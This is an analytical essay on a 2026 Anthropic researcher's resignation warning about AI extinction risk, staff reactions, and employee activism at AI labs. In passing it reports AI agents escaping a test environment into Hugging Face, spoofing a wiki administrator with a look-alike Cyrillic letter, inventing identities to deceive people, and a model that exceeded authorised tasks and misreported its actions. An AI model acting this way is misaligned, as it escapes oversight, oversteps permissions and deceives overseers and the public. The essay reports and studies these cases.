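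Coxon lost his Anthropic equity by leaving early, which is good evidence that he wasn't in it for the money. The evidence for Daniel Kokotajlo is somewhat stronger, because he risked his OpenAI shares only to keep the right to criticise the company. Coxon would have lost his equity even if he had said nothing, so his sacrifice shows that he badly wanted to leave. His reasons for speaking have to be judged separately, and he also benefited from the exposure of appearing on national television all week.

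He also kept the equity he earned in more than two years at OpenAI, which could well be worth more than the Anthropic shares he gave up. This makes his incentives harder to judge. If governments banned improvements to AI models, OpenAI's shares would presumably fall, so in that sense he was arguing against his own financial interest. But people who think that talk of superhuman AI mostly serves to attract investors can point out that he still owns part of an AI company.

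Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes this argument about AI insiders in general. It argues that when they warn their product could destroy humanity, they also present their work as supremely important and deserving of enormous investment, while the harm AI is already doing gets ignored. Jacobin also points out that the warnings haven't hurt business. But that doesn't show they were meant as advertising, and someone trying to sell a product would be unlikely to ask for a ban on improving it. The argument is stronger against executives who give such warnings and keep selling than against a researcher who has left.

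### What Hubinger and Marks confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that people at Anthropic really did believe AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

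Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. Nolan quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He also said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

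These statements supported some of what Coxon had said much better than the rest.

| Coxon's claim | What current staff said |
|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Hubinger and Marks both agreed |
| It could happen by the end of the decade | Hubinger gave a figure for the next ten years |
| Executives are more afraid than they sound | Marks said concern rises with seniority |
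| Anthropic races because it distrusts its rivals | Marks said this of AI companies generally, and added commercial pressure |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best |

The two timeframes are easy to confuse. Coxon meant roughly the next four years, and Hubinger meant the next ten. If Hubinger's 10% risk were spread evenly over the decade, about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. He may well think the risk comes early, and 4% is still appalling, so the two men do not contradict each other. But Hubinger did not endorse the more alarming timetable that most people had read.

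Hubinger and Marks strongly corroborated Coxon's account of what the staff believe, because they knew their own and their colleagues' views independently of him. They also spoke while Anthropic was preparing for its public share sale, an awkward time to say that the company had no plan for its most dangerous product.

Agreement among Anthropic's employees that AI could cause extinction is weaker evidence of the danger than the same agreement would be among engineers who had joined for some other reason. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and for years the company has attracted people who were already worried about extinction. Its employees have also read the same papers and talked to one another constantly. The three General Electric engineers were similarly connected, since they belonged to one spiritual movement, but the conviction Anthropic's employees share is about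 the very thing in dispute.

Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Most of those researchers did not work at Anthropic, so the survey partly addresses the worry about like-minded colleagues. But the survey question had no deadline, while Hubinger put the chance at 10% within ten years, which is a considerably more pessimistic forecast.

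Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was probably the most useful thing anyone said that week. He is responsible for much of that work, so he knows whether there is a plan. Specialists had heard this before, since he had argued publicly in November 2025 that alignment was still a hard, unsolved problem. But many more people read it in his reply to Coxon than had read it on a research forum.

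### Two resignations in February

Seven months earlier, two other researchers had publicly announced their departures within days of each other and drawn much less attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted a letter on 9 February saying that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, including AI. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at the company, and that he might study poetry.

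Sharma had been at Anthropic for years and worked directly on safety, so he was a better witness than Coxon in almost every respect. Lichtenberg reports that his letter got about a million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours. But it did not describe a decision he objected to or ask for anything in particular, so readers who wanted to act on it would not have known how.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned that week as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she argued that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs because they thought it had nothing to sell them, and that advertising based on this information could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. She thought OpenAI's first advertisements would probably follow its rules, but that the revenue would later give the company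 an incentive to override those rules, as had happened at Facebook.

Like Coxon, Hitzig had seen little actual wrongdoing and was predicting it from a company's incentives. But her prediction is far easier to test, because people can watch what OpenAI does with its advertisements. She also proposed remedies specific enough for a regulator to write into rules, such as independent control over how the company uses conversations. If the warnings that are easiest to check got the most attention, hers would have received much more than Coxon's.

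### Why so many people saw it

X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so the 169 million views came from far fewer people. The comparison with earlier resignations should still be roughly fair, because X counted those views the same way. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike.

People who saw Coxon's post were less likely to repost it than people who saw Sharma's. The 164,000 reposts that paddo counted come to about one per thousand views, compared with about five per thousand for Sharma. A post's repost rate normally falls as it travels beyond the author's followers, so this doesn't show that Sharma wrote the better message. It does suggest that Coxon's post stood out because of how many people came across it, including people who had never followed anyone in AI.

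Some of that was due to preparation. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, paddo reports, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes of that post. He began giving interviews the same day. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously, according to Forlini, quoted in Garfinkle (2026), *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*.

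Forlini and her editor also thought the summer's hacking incidents had prepared people to listen. An OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes two more cases. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to coordinate their work. They made an account that looked like the administrator's by swapping one Latin letter for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it told anyone. In the other, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing invented human identities and used them to trick people.

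The incidents added a lot to Coxon's credibility, though Moody fairly objects that calling them "rogue" makes software sound like a person with motives. When Leike resigned in 2024, readers had to imagine a model doing something its makers had not asked for. By September 2026 they could read about three such cases, and none of the reports depended on Coxon. People were also increasingly worried about jobs and data centres' electricity use, which may have made them readier to believe bad things about AI companies in general.

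Paddo thinks the thread spread instead because senior people who still worked at the labs agreed with it. When earlier employees left, their old colleagues had mostly stayed silent. This time, besides Hubinger and Marks, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that it was a time for "extreme caution", and two of OpenAI's safety staff said the labs should slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which people start to state an opinion they had kept private once they see others do so.

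Garfinkle was reminded of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. That comparison helps paddo's case. Google replied that hundreds of its people had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reached Lemoine's conclusion, and the story faded once Google fired him.

The incidents and the agreement of colleagues cannot fully explain the political response to Coxon's resignation. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing AI development. The letter was also backed by the incidents and had the support of far more insiders than Coxon did, yet Lichtenberg found that it drew a much weaker political response. It lacked a single person's story and a sentence as blunt as "kill us all".

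The wording probably mattered more than Lichtenberg allows. He describes Leike's post as nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike complained that OpenAI's safety culture was losing out to "shiny products", which sounds like an argument over budgets, while Coxon told readers that they might die soon. The February resignations also lacked such a warning, but they came before the incidents, so they can't help distinguish the two explanations. One viral post can't show how much each cause contributed.

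### Who was helping him?

Critics attacked Coxon's independence on two grounds. On 15 September Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, published a post about Coxon's earlier ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think the risk of extinction from AI deserves priority. Others had already alleged that fellowships for AI safety advocates had paid for his stance. Paddo thought this evidence was thin but noted that nobody had answered it.

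Past ties of this kind are a reason to suspect a knowledge bias, because Coxon's resignation is weak evidence of what he saw in the labs if he was convinced of the danger before he joined one. However, he spent three years making models more capable, which would be strange if he had arrived believing that nobody should. Something seems to have changed his mind, or at least his view of what he could accept. Goertzel also has an interest, since a ban on improving AI models would stop his own work.

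The second, more serious accusation came on 24 September, when the news site Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm for many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said that he was not working with any third parties. A source whom the site described as having direct knowledge said DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a leading advocate of stopping AI development, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. A forum post by SmokingJoe (2026), *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, preserves the site's own summary.

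The problem is the denial, not the help itself. Frances Haugen had lawyers from a whistleblower charity, and the General Electric engineers called in the press before they left the company. A 27-year-old about to accuse two of the most valuable companies in the world would be foolish to handle fifty journalists alone.

How bad the denial was depends on what he meant by it and when he made it. He may have meant that nobody had paid him to resign or written his posts for him. That would have been misleading, because most listeners would take the denial to cover a publicist, but not necessarily a lie. He might also have hired the firm afterward, once interview requests started coming in. If DEY. was already arranging his appearances when he told people he was working with nobody, he said something false about a matter he knew well.

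Pirate Wires relied on anonymous sources, and its vocabulary ("safetyists", "panic") is clearly unsympathetic to AI safety advocates. The Wall Street Journal's 18-minute head start shows that somebody had told at least one newspaper beforehand, but Coxon could have done that himself. Soares's bookings would be better evidence if the source is right about them, since DEY. could hardly have timed them without a tip. That tip might have come from Coxon, a friend or a reporter. Dated emails between Coxon and the firm would settle the question.

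Coxon's critics disagree about whom he was serving. Jacobin argues that warnings like his help to sell AI, and Tenbarge's subtitle describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Pirate Wires suspects he was serving campaigners who want to regulate or stop the industry. A publicist for people who want AI development halted has no obvious reason to raise Anthropic's share price, so evidence for Pirate Wires' theory counts against the other two.

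### Was he sincere, candid and right?

It makes more sense to ask separately whether Coxon believed his warning, whether he was open about how he delivered it, and whether it was true. Because people treat his honesty as a single question, the dispute over DEY. tends to overshadow everything else about him.

Coxon very probably believed what he said. He left two months before a payout and gave up his career in the industry, and people who knew the same companies said he had described their views correctly. Having a publicist doesn't weaken this evidence, because people who believe everyone is in danger have more reason than most to hire one.

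His candour is in more doubt. If the Pirate Wires report is accurate, listeners have reason to be warier of claims that rest only on his word. He made few such claims. The main one is that executives sound calmer in public than in private, and Marks's remark about senior employees gives it some support.

Whether Coxon was right about the danger depends on how fast models improve, whether researchers find a way to align them in time, and whether the companies or governments could slow down if they had to. He was one of several thousand people who had seen the labs' work, and he brought no measurement that others lacked. The evidence for the danger would be almost unchanged if he were a fraud, because the hacking incidents and Hubinger's statement do not depend on him.

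Campaigners who made Coxon the face of the cause took a risk. If a movement asks people to trust a former insider's character, damage to his reputation also weakens its argument. The tobacco industry spent heavily trying to discredit Jeffrey Wigand but had little success, largely because his former employer's own documents supported him.

### Politicians and the public

Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

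Lichtenberg also counts Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a bill to pause AI development as part of this response. But paddo points out that Sanders was drafting the bill before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have been the reason for it, though it may have brought the bill more attention.

Cruz is the more interesting case because he has generally favoured light regulation of AI. In the experiments on political rumours, people were sometimes more willing to believe an unexpected source, and a Republican committee chairman who is frightened of AI would be one. But calling something scary commits a senator to very little, and even the children's safety bill that the Senate passed after Haugen's testimony never became law.

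Public opinion moved less than the number of views might suggest, if it moved at all. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% when the same question was asked a month before. Each figure had a margin of error of about three points. The margin for the difference between two such polls is larger, since both can be wrong:

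√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

A three-point rise is therefore well within what chance could produce. Opinion may have shifted by that much or somewhat more, but the poll can't show it. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to Coxon, because there was more news in the same weeks about AI agents breaking into computer systems. Many other polls from that autumn found Americans worried about AI, but they asked different questions, so their results can't be compared to measure his effect.

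### What the companies did

Anthropic initially told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that AI companies should control how fast they advance. He told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

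Chief executives very rarely say this about someone who has just accused their company of gambling with people's lives. Most research on criticism within groups would have predicted a different response, since Coxon was a newcomer who went straight to the general public. People probably listened to him because he was repeating something that many of his colleagues and their boss already thought, and because he had not accused any of them of bad faith.

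Amodei agreed with Coxon more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon wanted governments or the public to have a say and was open to a temporary ban. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and proposed that Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. Paddo concluded on 13 September that Amodei's agreement had "cost nothing and changed nothing".

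Later events count against that verdict. In October Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and on 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models. These were real changes, although Anthropic can reverse them at any time.

It is much less clear that Coxon caused them. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation, but it began with two worries that were older than Coxon's posts: AI systems that speed up their own development, and the attack on Hugging Face. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training to investigate the incidents, according to Nolan, and some of Anthropic's founders had signed the July letter. Amodei would quite likely have published something similar that autumn even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic. But the subject had drawn a hundred million views, which gave him good reason to publish sooner and to say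 more plainly that he agreed.

The same caution applies to OpenAI. Garfinkle reports that, a few days after the resignation, Sam Altman cited concerns about AI safety as the reason OpenAI would not go public in 2026. But Nolan had reported on 9 September, before Altman spoke, that the offering was already slipping towards 2027. Safety may have been one reason for the delay, but it was also a more attractive explanation to give publicly than the others.

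Coxon's clearest effect was on what people at the labs would say in public. In one week, Anthropic's head of alignment science gave odds on human extinction, and its chief executive sided with Coxon, who had quit over that risk. Afterwards it was harder for the labs to dismiss the next such warning as the view of a disgruntled outsider. Coxon's effect on the pace of development, which he wanted slowed, is less clear. Anthropic delayed its next model in November, but no company had agreed to the ban he had suggested.

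## Employees who spoke out and stayed

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed much of Jacob Coxon's warning without resigning from Anthropic. Staff at Google and OpenAI have also opposed their employers' decisions while keeping their jobs, and have won some clear victories, mostly over contracts, chief executives or political donations. It is much harder to find a case where employees stopped a lab from building something they thought was dangerous.

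### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. Many employees learned about it only in early 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. In May 2018 Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees had resigned over the project.

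On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Pichai published a set of principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. Google would still work with the military in other areas.

More than 300 people signed the petition for each one who resigned. This is close to Hirschman's best case, in which a few people leave early as a warning and most stay to press for a change. The resignations probably made the petition more alarming to managers, who were competing hard for AI researchers and could not tell how many signatories would leave next. Giving in also cost the company little. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, and the company's revenue in 2017 was about $111 billion, although leaked emails showed that managers hoped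 the work would grow to $250 million a year.

Other contractors took over the work, and the Pentagon was still using Maven in 2026. Google's promise lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Two of its leaders, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. By then Google had also become more willing to confront protesters. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The 2018 protesters had won a company policy, which managers could reverse when staff had less power over them.

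Competition makes promises like this harder to keep. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected the Defense Department's terms for using its models, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes staff of the two companies who accused officials of playing the labs off against each other: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Unlike the Maven petitioners, who had to persuade only one employer, these signatories needed rival employers to refuse together.

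### The threat that brought Sam Altman back

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune reports that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led the push to remove him. Greg Brockman lost his place as chairman and resigned the same day.

Within three days of Sam Altman's dismissal, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to quit unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Greg Brockman. In *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, Brockman recalls that about 95% of employees signed the letter and that the rush to sign briefly crashed Google Docs. Sutskever, one of the directors, signed too, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. Altman was back in charge within five days, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board.

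The threat to leave was unusually credible because employees could carry it out without risking their careers and had a strong financial reason to make it. Altman was going to lead a new research team at Microsoft (Fortune, 2023), and Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without Altman.

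Some employees signed without having carefully judged Altman. The board had barely explained itself, so most of the staff did not know what they were rejecting. Anyone who refused to sign would also have stood out, because nearly all of their colleagues had signed.

OpenAI staff made the industry's most effective threat to quit against a board that was supposed to put safety ahead of profit. Board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley took the risks of advanced AI seriously, though they had helped dismiss CEO Sam Altman because they did not trust him, not over a particular unsafe product. Even Jan Leike, who left in protest over safety six months later, said publicly that the board should resign.

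Employees would find it much harder to use the same threat of mass resignation to push for safety. Nearly everyone at OpenAI wanted the company and their shares to survive, and nearly everyone cared about the exit agreements in 2024, but slowing down would divide the staff. If a tenth of them threatened to leave over a dangerous model, managers could replace many of those employees and might find the company easier to run without them.

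### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

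The request was modest, as the signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately and did not say when anyone should use the tools. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". Some wanted to go further than the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

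akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories.

| Employer | Signatories | Senior signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| OpenAI | 330 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist |
| Google | 191 | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 62 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist |
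| Others | 18 | John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines |

The number of signatories had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026), about a hundred times the number who signed "Right to Warn" in 2024. They included roughly a tenth of Anthropic's staff.

But the 2024 signatories wanted their employers to give up control over what staff could say, while the 2026 signatories wanted help from the government, and their bosses agreed with them. An Anthropic researcher who signs alongside her chief executive is hardly opposing the company, so her signature is good evidence of what she believes but only weak evidence that she would defy anyone over it. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's list, signed anonymously, some of them presumably because they saw a risk in being identified.

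Schulman gave the best reason for a letter like this when he said he signed because it helped to establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. A researcher may privately want to slow down but assume that her counterparts at a rival lab do not. Once she sees hundreds of their names on the letter, she has less reason to think that caution at her own company would let the rival get ahead.

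Reuters reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. Encode campaigns for AI regulation, so the signatories had help from advocates, as Coxon reportedly did, but the signatories' help was public.

OpenAI's leaders embraced the letter. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause, and Amodei signed the letter himself. Meta's position was less clear. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg argued that wide access to "personal superintelligence" was the safeguard people needed.

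The companies' conduct over the next few weeks did not closely match who had signed the letter. In August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Days later, OpenAI paused some of its work after finding that its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was responding to its test results and to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and would probably have paused even without the letter.

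The government already had some power to restrict models. Nolan notes that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. The signatories wanted a more predictable system, with the same rules for every company and a way to verify that rivals were following them.

### Paying to oppose the president of OpenAI

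A smaller group at OpenAI disagreed more openly with one of the company's leaders, Brockman. He and his wife Anna had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a network that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The network includes a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Constantin (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance* that tech workers and unions launched a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, in June 2026 to counter the industry's money.

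*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave the new group more than $215,000. Most of the money came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who gave $200,000. Three colleagues gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe said that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

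The employees could not come close to matching Brockman. By the end of June, Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised $75.8 million and the Guardrails Alliance about $742,000, a hundredth as much. But money did not decide everything. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, narrowly lost his primary for Congress even though groups that favoured safeguards spent more than $19 million to support him and Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him.

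OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) says that employees, whichever side they support, may donate to political groups or advise them in a personal capacity, and that no outside group speaks for the company. OpenAI had made no political donations itself and had no employee-funded political committee. The policy is formally even-handed, but a president's political activity is harder to separate from the company than an engineer's. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had also advised on setting up Leading the Future. A spokesperson quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* said he was no longer involved.

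Employees challenged Lehane about the network at a meeting in May, and Brockman backed down in June. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), he told staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and that the couple had no plans to give more than the $25 million they had already donated. His decision did not become public until the end of September.

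The headline of Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, gives the staff the credit. They probably deserve much of it, since Brockman himself named the effect on colleagues as the problem. But the couple had not sent the second donation in the first quarter, when Leading the Future had expected it, so they may have had doubts before the May meeting. The employees' gifts to the Guardrails Alliance became public in July, too late to have caused the decision.

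Speaking out inside the company therefore achieved more than the donations did. It kept $25 million out of one side's campaign, over a hundred times what the seven employees had given to the other. This did not cripple Leading the Future, which also had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October the Guardrails Alliance was still campaigning against candidates from both parties who had the industry's support.

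### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within the task a user had authorised and whether it reported honestly on what it had done. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions is particularly hard to supervise.

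OpenAI cancelled a new model after troubling behaviour in safety tests, which is the best recent evidence that people inside a lab can stop a launch. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) credits researchers with raising the concerns. OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers since 2024, but enough remained to run the tests and report the results.

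Unlike in the Maven protest, nobody had to sign a petition or threaten to leave. For the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a "blocking alignment evaluation" that a model had to pass before staff could use it. Formal checks like this make objecting part of a tester's job, so she can report a bad score without having to persuade colleagues that she is brave or loyal. But executives still decide what score is good enough. They also had other reasons for caution that September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems over the summer.

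OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. The tests had blocked one model and probably delayed the next, but development continued. The process worked as it should if researchers corrected the faults between the two models. But if they only trained the new model to do better on the same two tests, it may be no safer, and users could not easily tell the difference. Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which the company agreed to in November, may help settle which happened.

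Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. OpenAI could have released the model if it had weighed the results differently, and its chief scientist, Pachocki, was worried about where that freedom might lead. Three weeks earlier he had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then OpenAI had already started training its next model, and even someone as senior as Pachocki could more easily warn about the race than stop it.

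### Should a worried researcher stay?

People who worry about AI risk have argued for years over whether to work at frontier labs. The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours says some jobs there could do a lot to prevent a catastrophe and others could do substantial harm, so people should judge each job separately. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, urged 80,000 Hours to stop advertising any jobs at OpenAI. He thought OpenAI's exit agreements and its treatment of the Superalignment team showed that applicants could not trust the company, even for safety work. 80,000 Hours continued to list safety and security jobs at OpenAI because it thought good people in them could still make an important difference.

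Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, has made one of the more persuasive cases for staying. He imagines a lab in a hurry, where managers mostly ignore the danger and about ten employees take it seriously. Those employees could not stop the lab from building a dangerous system. But if they understood the lab's systems and did not annoy too many colleagues, they might still get the lab to adopt easy precautions that outside campaigners could not install, such as monitoring what AI agents do.

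His argument can hold even when the employer isn't good, but only if staff can get things done with little support. It also gives them a reason to avoid arguments with managers. Many people who doubted the Vietnam War avoided such arguments to protect their influence, and lost it as a result.

Some researchers stay because they think a less careful person would take their place. The argument is often sound, but staying matters less if the replacement would do much of the same good. If a safety researcher would prevent ten serious mistakes a year and her replacement would prevent seven, she prevents only three by staying. Her departure does more damage if the lab leaves the job empty, as OpenAI did when its only dedicated ethicist left. An engineer whose work makes models more powerful can use the same reasoning to excuse it, since someone else would do the work anyway. Researchers are tempted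 to think they are hard to replace when their work does good, but not when it does harm.

The line between those two kinds of work is not always clear. Paul Christiano helped develop training from human feedback partly to align AI systems, and it later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. Labs can also use respected safety researchers to reassure recruits and legislators, whether or not managers take the researchers' advice.

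Self-censorship is a serious reason to leave, as Miles Brundage found when OpenAI's reviews made it hard for him to publish. Hubinger's public estimate of the odds of human extinction shows that staff can now say alarming things openly, at least at a company whose chief executive largely agrees. The OpenAI donors are better evidence of tolerance, because they openly opposed a leader of their own company. Neither case shows what would happen to an employee who published the results of a failed safety test that her managers wanted to keep quiet. Resigning would give her more freedom to share her opinions than her evidence, because she would still owe the company confidentiality. California's whistleblower law covers current employees more clearly than former ones, which is a practical reason to report a specific danger before resigning.

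Equity can distort a researcher's judgement without her noticing. An employee with millions of dollars in shares has a financial reason to believe that her lab is the careful one, and people easily believe what benefits them. She can reduce this bias by selling the shares the company allows her to sell, or by promising to give her shares away. Giving them away removes the personal gain but not all of the bias, because a higher share price would still mean more money for causes she cares about.

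An employee who stays could list in advance the events that would make her resign, such as the release of a model that failed an alignment test, and give the list to a friend outside the industry. The friend owns no shares in the lab and doesn't need its managers' goodwill, so he is more likely than she is to notice if she starts making excuses for events on the list.
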